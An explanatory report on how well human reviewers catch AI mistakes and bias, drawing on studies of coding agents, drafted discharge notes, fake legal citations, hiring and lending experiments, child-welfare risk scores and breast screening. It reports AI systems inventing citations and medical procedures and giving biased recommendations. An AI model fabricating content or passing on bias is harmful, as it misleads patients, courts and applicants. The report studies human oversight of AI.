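Software developers now routinely have to check the work of coding agents, AI systems that plan a change to a program, edit the files and run tests with little help. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) set limits on the agent beforehand, sometimes agreed a plan with it, and reviewed the result afterwards, but did little monitoring while it worked. Other kinds of agent depend on people too. In a survey of 86 deployed agent systems by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

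Wang and colleagues also cite the experiment that Dissanayake and colleagues ran after their interviews, which tracked reviewers through each step of a check. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python, a programming language, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it was wrong and visibly failed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

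Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result. One task was to write code that kept a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this error, but a participant who thought to test refunds could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

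In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks, so laziness probably doesn't explain most of the misses. In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases participants tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those attempts produced evidence of the defect. In five cases participants had evidence of the defect but did not understand it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. The other 34 misses happened because participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect.

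Participants had little idea that they were missing defects. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, and average confidence was nearly as high after a miss as after a catch. An organisation therefore learns very little by asking reviewers to confirm that they are satisfied with an output. Time was more informative. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the defect, so requiring everyone to spend ten minutes would not necessarily double the catch rate.

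Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In the mammogram experiment, people who knew the subject also did better, while Greek teachers who were more confident with technology tended to defer to the AI more. Subject knowledge seems to help reviewers catch errors more than familiarity with the technology does, though even the most skilled groups missed many errors.

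Participants also did better once they expected mistakes. The researchers showed them their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the increase, but one participant said that the results made them suspect a trap. If suspicion contributed, experiments may overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes, because people in a laboratory soon guess that someone has planted them, while clinicians at work have no such hint.

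A visible failure may make reviewers more suspicious only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the pattern suggestive, so it needs a larger test.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, so it is not a general catch rate for programmers. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in another. The tasks were also short, and at least one participant admitted to trying less hard because the work felt unimportant. Professional developers who know their own code might do better, although they also review much larger changes.

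### An invented splint

Human reviewers do catch AI errors, and sometimes most reviewers catch the same one. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested a drafting tool at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, then edited AI drafts for the same cases. In one draft, the AI had recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the invented procedures, but the least experienced one left them in.

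This is a better result than Biro's, and several features of the task may explain it. The physicians had written a note for the same patient by hand in a session that ended only an hour earlier, so they could compare the draft with their own version of events. A reviewer new to the case could not do this. Whether the patient received a splint may also have been easier to check than a judgement about how long to wait before a test. The result also rests on a single invention, and even if we treat the six physicians as independent tests, five catches out of six are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%.

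Song and colleagues also found that six of the 50 drafts left something out. Of the notes the physicians had written by hand for those six cases, 58% left out the same item. They took this to mean the missing details were not very important. As with the norovirus draft, people could disagree about whether these drafts contained an error.

### What court filings and medical papers record

The most public failures of human review have come from lawyers. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since built a database of similar court decisions from around the world. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the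 researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

Charlotin includes a case when a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually invented citations but sometimes false quotations or misdescribed rulings. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough. The database does not cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court, and a few entries are doubtful. In one Missouri case, the court later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person had made the errors without AI. Other trackers use different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected and confirmed British cases together, so its total is not directly comparable with Charlotin's.

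Most of the people in Charlotin's database had no lawyer. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 of more than 2,000 cases involved licensed lawyers. In the United States, the lawyers' share was about 40% in June 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The lawyers' cases are the relevant ones here because lawyers are trained reviewers with a professional duty to check.

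Invented citations are also unusually easy to catch, because a lawyer can look up each case with free tools. When one reaches a judge, probably nobody looked it up. Hicks describes mistakes that are much harder to see, such as citing a real case for a point it does not make, or conceding an argument unnecessarily. A lawyer who looks up every citation will find that all the cases exist and may stop there. Lawyers who are caught do not always check more carefully afterwards. In June 2026 Masnick, of the technology site Techdirt, reported that lawyers for a campaign group had cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

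Workload probably plays a part. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers, decided up to October 2025, and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff, which is plausible, but the 90% figure does not show that small firms check less carefully than large ones. That would require knowing how many AI-assisted filings each kind of firm produces.

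No one can calculate a catch rate from the database, because it records only errors that the lawyer missed and someone else noticed. Suppose that 800 filings with invented material got past the lawyers who signed them. Lawyers would have caught half of the faulty drafts if they had corrected another 800 before filing, and 99% if they had corrected another 79,200, but the public record would be the same in both cases. The database also omits errors that no one has noticed, and whether an error is noticed depends partly on the opposing party. In one Connecticut case, the judge remarked that the opposing party had no lawyer and so could not be expected to alert the court to the false citations.

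Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases of AI hallucinations in court filings in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin does not regard them as a major problem because there are so few cases, which may well be right about the risk to courts. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If better models explain it, the decline is no evidence of better review, because a lawyer who catches half of all invented citations will file half as many when the AI invents half as many.

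Fabricated references also appear in medical journals. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports on an audit in *The Lancet* by Columbia University researcher Maxim Topaz and colleagues. They checked 97 million citations in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found more than 4,000 references to works that do not exist, in nearly 3,000 papers. The share of papers with at least one such reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. At the time of the audit, publishers had not retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

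This evidence is better than the court record in one respect, because Topaz's team searched the papers systematically instead of relying on complaints. It therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how common invented references are in published papers, although AI may not have produced all of them. It can't show what share of invented references authors, peer reviewers and editors caught, because an audit of published papers doesn't count those removed before publication. For example, Topaz began the audit after an AI tool added a false reference to one of Topaz's own manuscripts and the journal queried it before publication. The rise since 2023 could mean that authors are checking less, or only that more of them use AI.

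### The measurement that would settle it

Measuring how often reviewers catch AI errors requires knowing how many errors reached them in ordinary work, when they did not expect a test. None of the experiments or records above provides all of this information. A hospital could collect it by saving a random sample of AI drafts and the replies clinicians sent. Independent experts with the full record and plenty of time would then judge both versions without knowing which was which. Comparing their verdicts would show how often clinicians caught the AI's errors and how often they wrongly overrode it.

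The sample would have to be fairly large. If one draft in 20 is wrong, 2,000 drafts contain about 100 errors, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about 10 percentage points. If one in 200 is wrong, the hospital would need 20,000 drafts for the same precision. Adding planted errors to the queue, as airport screeners' software does, would then take less work, provided that they are rare and resemble the tool's real mistakes. The experts would need to agree beforehand on what counts as an error, or disputes like the one over omitted details would obscure the result.

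An organisation as busy as BJC HealthCare and WashU could collect the drafts easily, but judging them would take longer. At ten minutes for each draft and its reply, judging 2,000 pairs would take one clinician about 330 hours, or roughly two months of working time.

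## Do human reviewers correct biased AI recommendations?

In two large experiments, reviewers mostly adopted an AI's bias in their own decisions. Child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania did better with a flawed algorithm, probably because they had information about each family that the algorithm did not use.

As with the drafted replies to patients, bias in hiring advice is visible only across many decisions, but a reviewer sees one case at a time. If an AI recommends a man who interviewed well over a woman with a better degree, that choice is defensible on its own. Reviewers also have their own preferences, which may lead them to approve biased advice or overrule fair advice.

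### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested both possibilities with people who make such decisions for a living. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants" for jobs and loans. They measured how well the applicants worked by having them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes, and how well they repaid by giving them a loan that tripled in value and letting them choose how much to pay back.

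The researchers then trained AI models to predict these results. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. All earned more if the person they chose did more sums or repaid more money.

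Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one, despite the warning.

Even this weak influence changed the overall pattern. Without advice, the professionals favoured women over comparable men. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The professionals also favoured Germans when they had no advice, but the fair AI did not reduce this preference, and the generic AI led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals may have held their views on nationality more firmly because they considered it more important than gender, which they rated the least important characteristic, but the experiment did not test this.

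The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups. This is some evidence against the worry that people would use a neutral score as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely, but it also means that the fair AI did not make the professionals set their preferences aside.

Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the professionals and held group sessions with them. Participants saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and complained that they seldom learned whether a decision had turned out well. Interviews with 13 volunteers cannot establish how common these attitudes are, but they suggest why the warning failed. A reviewer may recognise that advice is biased but not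 see correcting it as part of the job. The payments in the experiment also discouraged correction, because most participants would have earned the most by following the AI they were given, even if it was the discriminatory one.

### Choosing between equally good résumés

Reviewers followed biased advice much more closely in an American experiment on race. *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online, few of whom had much hiring experience. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white men and two of them men from one other racial group. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked him. In the remaining rounds, participants therefore had to pick two candidates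 from one racial group and one from the other.

The researchers simulated the AI, which let them set its bias. Under "severe" bias, it recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. Under "moderate" bias, it favoured one group about as often as three real language models had favoured white candidates in a separate test.

Without AI advice, participants chose white and other candidates at similar rates. With severely biased advice about high-status jobs, such as construction manager, they picked a majority from the favoured group about 90% of the time, whichever group that was. For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper, the figure was about 85%. Under moderate bias, it was between 70% and 77%, close to the rate at which the AI favoured the group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports the 90% figure for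 moderately biased advice, but Wilson and colleagues found it under severe bias. Moderate bias is more realistic, so 75% is the better figure to remember, and it is still a large shift from an even split.

The 90% and the Joint Research Centre's 55% measure different things, so the European professionals were not necessarily more independent of the AI. They chose between applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, whereas the Americans chose between equally qualified candidates. The Americans could therefore follow the AI without lowering the quality of the shortlist, and they had no reason to disagree with it based on the résumés. A recruiter who has met the candidates may have more information to judge them by.

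Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4 percentage points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, such as white men in high-status jobs, but by 49 points when equally severe bias contradicted those stereotypes. They may have recognised only the familiar kind of bias.

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that employers could reduce the problem with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone links, say, a racial group with high status. Participants who took the test before screening résumés made choices that were about 13 percentage points less stereotyped. This is weak support for buying such training, because although task order had a significant effect overall, none of the individual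 comparisons behind the 13 points was statistically significant, and participants' test scores did not predict their decisions.

### Hotline workers who overruled a score

Since August 2016, software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has scored reports of possible child neglect from 1 to 20. To set the score, it uses county records to predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. The first version also predicted whether they would receive another report. A hotline worker and a supervisor then decide whether to investigate. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor decides against it.

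A technical fault made some of the scores wrong for more than a year. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether staff had followed the wrong ones. Staff investigated 66% of all the cases that the screen marked for default investigation, compared with 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and only about 30% of the rest.

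This is good evidence that automation bias is not inevitable, because the decisions were real and the people making them did not know about the fault. But people can correct wrong scores without correcting bias, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gap between Black and white children changed little after the tool was introduced.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with a hypothetical rule under which the county would automatically investigate every score of 15 or more. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculation with better data that the county supplied later. Under the automatic rule, the county would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0%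 of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, some of the gap in investigation rates may be justified if children in one group are in greater danger, and the data can't show how much. Second, the researchers chose the cut-off of 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as staff ordered, but on the corrected data it would have covered roughly 59% of Black and white children, compared with 47% for staff. In the original data, however, staff had the smaller gap at every cut-off the researchers tried. The correction also changed the accuracy result from a small advantage for the algorithm to a small advantage for staff, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

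Staff seem to have narrowed the gap largely without aiming to. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 of them. Many said the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services, and did not properly account for the allegation itself. In one case the tool gave the maximum score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have achieved nothing. Black families in the county tend to have more contact with public services, so discounting that history narrows the racial gap even if nobody thinks about race. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Some caseworkers also allowed for prejudice among the people who report families.

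### Information, experience and discretion

The hotline staff had three advantages that might explain their better results. The clearest is that they heard the call and could open the county's records, which gave them outside evidence for judging a score. The European professionals saw only the characteristics that the AI had used, and the Americans saw résumés of equal quality. Reviewers in that position can disagree with the AI only by weighing the same facts differently, so their own preferences can easily influence the decision.

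Experience probably helped too, since the staff whom De-Arteaga and colleagues studied had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, another analysis of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the tool's scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without the scores. If that difference comes from training, and not just from who stays in the job, a county could lose its best reviewers as older staff retire.

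The case for letting staff contradict the machine is weaker. De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend it, but participants in both experiments were completely free to do so and still passed on the machine's bias. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared decisions before and after Allegheny's tool arrived, and estimated that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points and the gap in removals from home within three months by 1.7 points. The improvement was concentrated among high-risk cases, where staff had the least discretion because investigation is usually the default.

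Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so their findings call for some caution. The corrected figures from Stapleton and colleagues show a smaller change in the investigation gap, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 after, though without the same statistical controls. Cheng's comparison is the right one for judging what the people contribute, although Rittenhouse and colleagues also correctly object that it is purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to run without people. The two findings are compatible, because staff may have reduced the algorithm's disparities while the algorithm reduced disparities in the staff's own decisions.

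### Checking cases and checking totals

An employer can look for bias by reviewing each recommendation or by auditing the totals. The invented example below shows why reviewing each recommendation can fail even with a careful reviewer. In each row, an AI compares a woman and a man for a job and gives a reason for its recommendation.

| Vacancy | Woman's advantage | Man's advantage | AI recommends | Reason given |
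|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More experience | Better degree | Man | Better degree |
| 2 | Better degree | More experience | Man | More experience |
| 3 | Better interview | More experience | Man | More experience |
| 4 | More experience | Better interview | Man | Better interview |
| 5 | Better degree | Better interview | Man | Better interview |
| 6 | Better interview | Better degree | Woman | Better interview |

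Each reason is acceptable on its own, so a reviewer who sees only one row would have no grounds to object. Across the six rows, men won five times, and a degree outweighed experience when the man had the degree but not when the woman did. Six cases prove little, since men would win at least five of them about 11% of the time if each were decided by a coin toss. If the same proportions held over 600 cases, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

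An audit can miss bias if it pools decisions about different jobs. For example, an AI that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs can look fair on average. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports an audit of 4 million real applications to 1,700 job postings, all screened by one company's AI. When the researchers pooled every posting, they found no adverse impact under the usual American test, which compares the rates at which an employer selects different groups. When they looked at each posting separately, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for jobs where the AI's recommendations failed that test for their group.

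The audit has to cover the final decisions as well as the AI's advice. An audit of the Joint Research Centre's fair AI alone would have found that it ignored nationality, but would have missed that the professionals using it still favoured Germans. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases. This data would at least let them see patterns that they cannot see in individual cases.

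Audits do not replace individual review, though. The totals in the table cannot show which of the five men should have lost, and an audit comes too late for the women already rejected. An audit also would not have revealed that the child with the score of 20 was in custody. Individual review is most useful when reviewers have facts that the AI lacks, while audits are most useful when the only evidence of unfairness is the pattern across many decisions.

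### Field data that would settle the question

To find out whether review lowers discrimination, an employer would need to record the AI's recommendation for every applicant, even when no reviewer sees it. It would then choose at random which applications reviewers judge with the recommendation and which they judge without it. Researchers could compare the gap between groups in the AI's recommendations, in decisions by people alone, and in decisions by people with the AI. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports on a similar experiment in child protection, which randomised workers' access to a risk score and found that access reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. Only 4% of the children involved were Black, so the result may not carry over to a county like Allegheny.

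If an employer shortlists about 30% of applicants, it would need roughly 1,300 applicants from each of two groups under each arrangement to measure a change in the gap between the groups' shortlisting rates to within five percentage points. If the bias varies between types of job, it would need that many for each type. A smaller gap would not prove that discrimination had fallen if the groups differed in their qualifications, so the researchers should add some matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

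Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the American résumé experiment, told HCAMag in *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy concerns. The Stanford audit shows that researchers can sometimes get a large part of it. The audit covers what the AI recommended, and those recommendations still need to be matched with whom each employer went on to interview and hire.

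## When does adding a human reviewer improve the result?

A reviewer improves the result when they correct more errors than they introduce. This depends on the AI as well as the reviewer, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more good outputs that the reviewer could make worse.

### The break-even error rate

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and w the wrongful override rate. A share e of the outputs is wrong, and the reviewer misses a share (1 − c) of those, so e(1 − c) of all outputs stay wrong. The remaining 1 − e were right, but the reviewer spoils a share w of them, which adds (1 − e)w. The error rate after review is therefore:

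e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

If an AI's error rate is e, and a reviewer corrects a fraction c of its wrong answers but changes a fraction w of its correct answers to wrong ones, review lowers the error rate when (1 − e)w is smaller than ec. This is the case when e > w/(w + c).

If a clinician catches 40% of wrong drafts and spoils 1% of good ones, the break-even error rate is 0.01/0.41, or about 2.4%. The table shows the effect of the same clinician's review on 10,000 drafts from better and worse tools.

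| AI's error rate | Wrong drafts before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong drafts after review | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 90 | 690 | 6.90% |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 | 3.95% |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 98 | 218 | 2.18% |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 99 | 159 | 1.59% |

If a clinician corrects 40% of a tool's errors but wrongly changes 1% of its correct answers, review cuts a 5% error rate to 3.95% but raises a 1% rate to 1.59%. The break-even point depends only on the ratio between the clinician's two rates, so it would stay the same if both halved. If rare errors make reviewers less watchful but no more careful with their edits, they catch fewer errors while still spoiling as many correct answers. At a catch rate of 20%, the tool would have to be wrong more than 4.8% of the time for review to help.

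Most of the experiments on catch rates did not report how often reviewers changed correct outputs to wrong ones. In the mammogram experiment, which did, readers gave the wrong grade about 20% of the time even when the suggested grade was right, and the most experienced group corrected about 45% of wrong suggestions. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong on more than 31% of scans. Grading a scan is partly a matter of judgement, so many of the errors readers introduced may have been only slightly off. Where a reviewer can look up the answer, as with an invented citation, review should hardly ever add errors.

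### Weighing errors by their cost

The formula counts every error equally, but an organisation may have good reason to give some errors more weight than others. At a 1% error rate, the clinician in the table corrects 40 drafts and adds errors to 99. Review still reduces harm if the average corrected error would have done more than about two and a half times as much damage as the average added error. That is plausible if clinicians catch missed emergencies and occasionally give the wrong opening hours, but much less so if they mostly adjust the tone and occasionally change a correct dose.

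Reviewing also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) estimates when checking is worth the time it takes. Suppose that an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten minutes to fix, while an uncaught error wastes ten hours later. Each catch then saves 590 minutes. A minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an error in a wrong draft, so it saves about 118 minutes on average when the draft is wrong. Checking is therefore worthwhile if more than about one draft in 118, or 0.85%, is wrong. The threshold would be higher if the model included cases where reviewers wrongly override correct drafts.

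A reviewer who balances time against harm in this way keeps checking until only about 0.85% of drafts would still go out with errors, whether the AI's initial error rate was 2% or 10%. A better AI saves this reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the AI is good enough to go unchecked. To be 95% confident that it has reached that point, an organisation would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

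Lijo also calculates how much time is lost when reviewers misjudge the AI. With the same figures and a fairly unreliable AI, reviewers who think it errs at a tenth of its true rate lose about 33 minutes per task, counting the later damage. Those who think it errs at ten times its true rate lose about seven. Being too suspicious therefore wastes less time than being too trusting, at least while a missed error takes up so much more time than a check. But real reviewers may not weigh things this way, because they spend the five minutes on the check themselves, while somebody else usually loses the ten hours to a missed error.

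### Whether the person or the AI does better alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on combining people with AI. This meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

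On average, people and AI together did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, where g measures a gap in standard deviations). The combination beat people working alone by a larger margin (g = 0.64). The AI improved people's results, but in many experiments it would have done better without them.

The −0.23 figure compares the human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone. In some experiments that was the person, so the figure is not the average effect of adding a reviewer to an AI. Splitting the experiments by which did better alone is more informative. Where people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), so adding a person to the AI clearly helped. Where the AI did better, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54).

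Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two tasks in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, and adding a person improved on that in only one. The researchers used the same interface for both tasks and recruited from the same pool of participants. People alone identified 81% of bird photographs correctly, and with the AI they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and with the AI they reached 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone.

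The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, so only c and w can explain the difference. For the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes to bring the error rate down to 10%. For the hotel reviews, people introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. Their hypothesis fits the code-review and mammogram experiments, where the people who knew the subject best caught the most errors.

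Before a hospital assigns reviewers, it can have them do a sample of the work unaided and compare their results with the AI's. Reviewers who do worse than the AI will probably make its output worse, unless they have information it lacks, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did.

The results also depended on the type of task. Combinations showed a loss when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Writing a reply to a patient is open-ended, so the portal may belong with the tasks that showed a gain, but a clinician who only decides whether to send a finished draft is choosing between fixed options.

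The results varied widely between experiments, and the AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. As AI outperforms people at more tasks, more uses will fall into the group where adding a person made the results worse.

### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this picture is too pessimistic. They reviewed all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and recorded what participants had a chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback. Without it, people have little way to learn when the AI is reliable.

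Studies with feedback tended to report better results (g = 0.12, against −0.17 without it), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. In those studies, the combination of person and AI tended to beat both of them working alone if there was feedback (g = 0.30), but did clearly worse than the better of the two if there wasn't (g = −0.31). Explanations may make bad advice more persuasive until people have seen some explained advice turn out to be wrong.

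Berger and colleagues rightly call this evidence tentative. None of the studies gave feedback to only some participants, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Only 24 results involved both feedback and explanations.

Their argument shows that people might do better in a well-designed workplace. It is a weaker defence of the usual kind of review, because most workplaces resemble the experiments without feedback. The bankers and recruiters whom the Joint Research Centre interviewed complained that they seldom learned how their decisions turned out, and a clinician who approves a slightly wrong reply may never learn of the error.

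### Teams checking published research

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that compared people, AI and a combination of the two at checking published research, itself a form of review. The 288 researchers formed 103 teams, and each team spent up to seven hours on a social science study. They tried to reproduce its results from the original data and code, looked for coding errors, and proposed further tests. At each event, the organisers used studies with errors that they knew about but had not made public.

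The organisers randomly assigned each team to work without AI, to use ChatGPT as it liked, or to let ChatGPT lead. In the AI-led teams, people could not read the study or its code and had to pass everything through the chatbot. Human-only teams reproduced the results 94% of the time, AI-assisted teams 91% and AI-led teams 37%.

AI-assisted teams clearly did better than the AI alone here, but no better than human-only teams, which found significantly more of the major coding errors. This only partly fits the meta-analysis. People were far better than the AI at this task, so the earlier pattern suggests that the combination should have beaten both. Perhaps the assisted teams followed ChatGPT's suggestions about where to look and read less of the code themselves, but the main comparison does not test this.

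The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the 37% is weak evidence of what current models could do alone. Brodeur and colleagues regard it as a lower bound. The AI-led teams also had no financial reason to try hard under frustrating rules. The errors that the assisted teams missed are a more lasting concern, because a better model could just as easily lead people to read less.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

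The Swedish MASAI trial, which raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, used AI to change how radiologists reviewed mammograms instead of just giving them an extra opinion. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, software gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans went to a single reader. That works out at roughly 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a fall of roughly 45%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a similar fall in reading work, 44%.

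The trial's final results appeared in January 2026. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues followed nearly 106,000 women for two years and counted interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next one. This count is the closest measure screening has of the cancers it misses. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

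Fewer cancers were missed with AI-supported reading (82 against 93), as Lund University says, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, and it succeeded. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference. But the AI group had about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 detected at screening and only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been detected within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or some may have been too slow-growing to cause harm. A two-year follow-up cannot show which.

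Even so, getting results at least as good with 44% less reading is a success. The radiologists spent their time where the AI's score suggested a second opinion was most likely to matter. Results from routine screening show a similar pattern. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens after AI was introduced, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and the workload fell by a third. But this compares two periods, and other things may have changed between them.

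MASAI had no group in which the AI read scans alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in that trial one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2% fewer. Both differences could be due to chance. On these figures, a radiologist with AI finds about 6% more cancers than AI alone, which is worth having in cancer screening but smaller than many people would expect.

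### Sending people only the doubtful cases

An organisation can go further than MASAI and let some outputs through without review, and the formula shows why this might work. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 10,000 drafts wrong. If the clinician with a 40% catch rate and a 1% wrongful override rate reviews them all, 159 end up wrong, as the table showed. Now suppose the software can pick out 1,000 doubtful drafts that contain 60 of the 100 errors. Their error rate is 6%, well above the break-even point. If the clinician reviews only those, they correct 24 and spoil about 9, so about 85 of the 10,000 drafts end up wrong. The clinician also has ten times as long for each draft they review.

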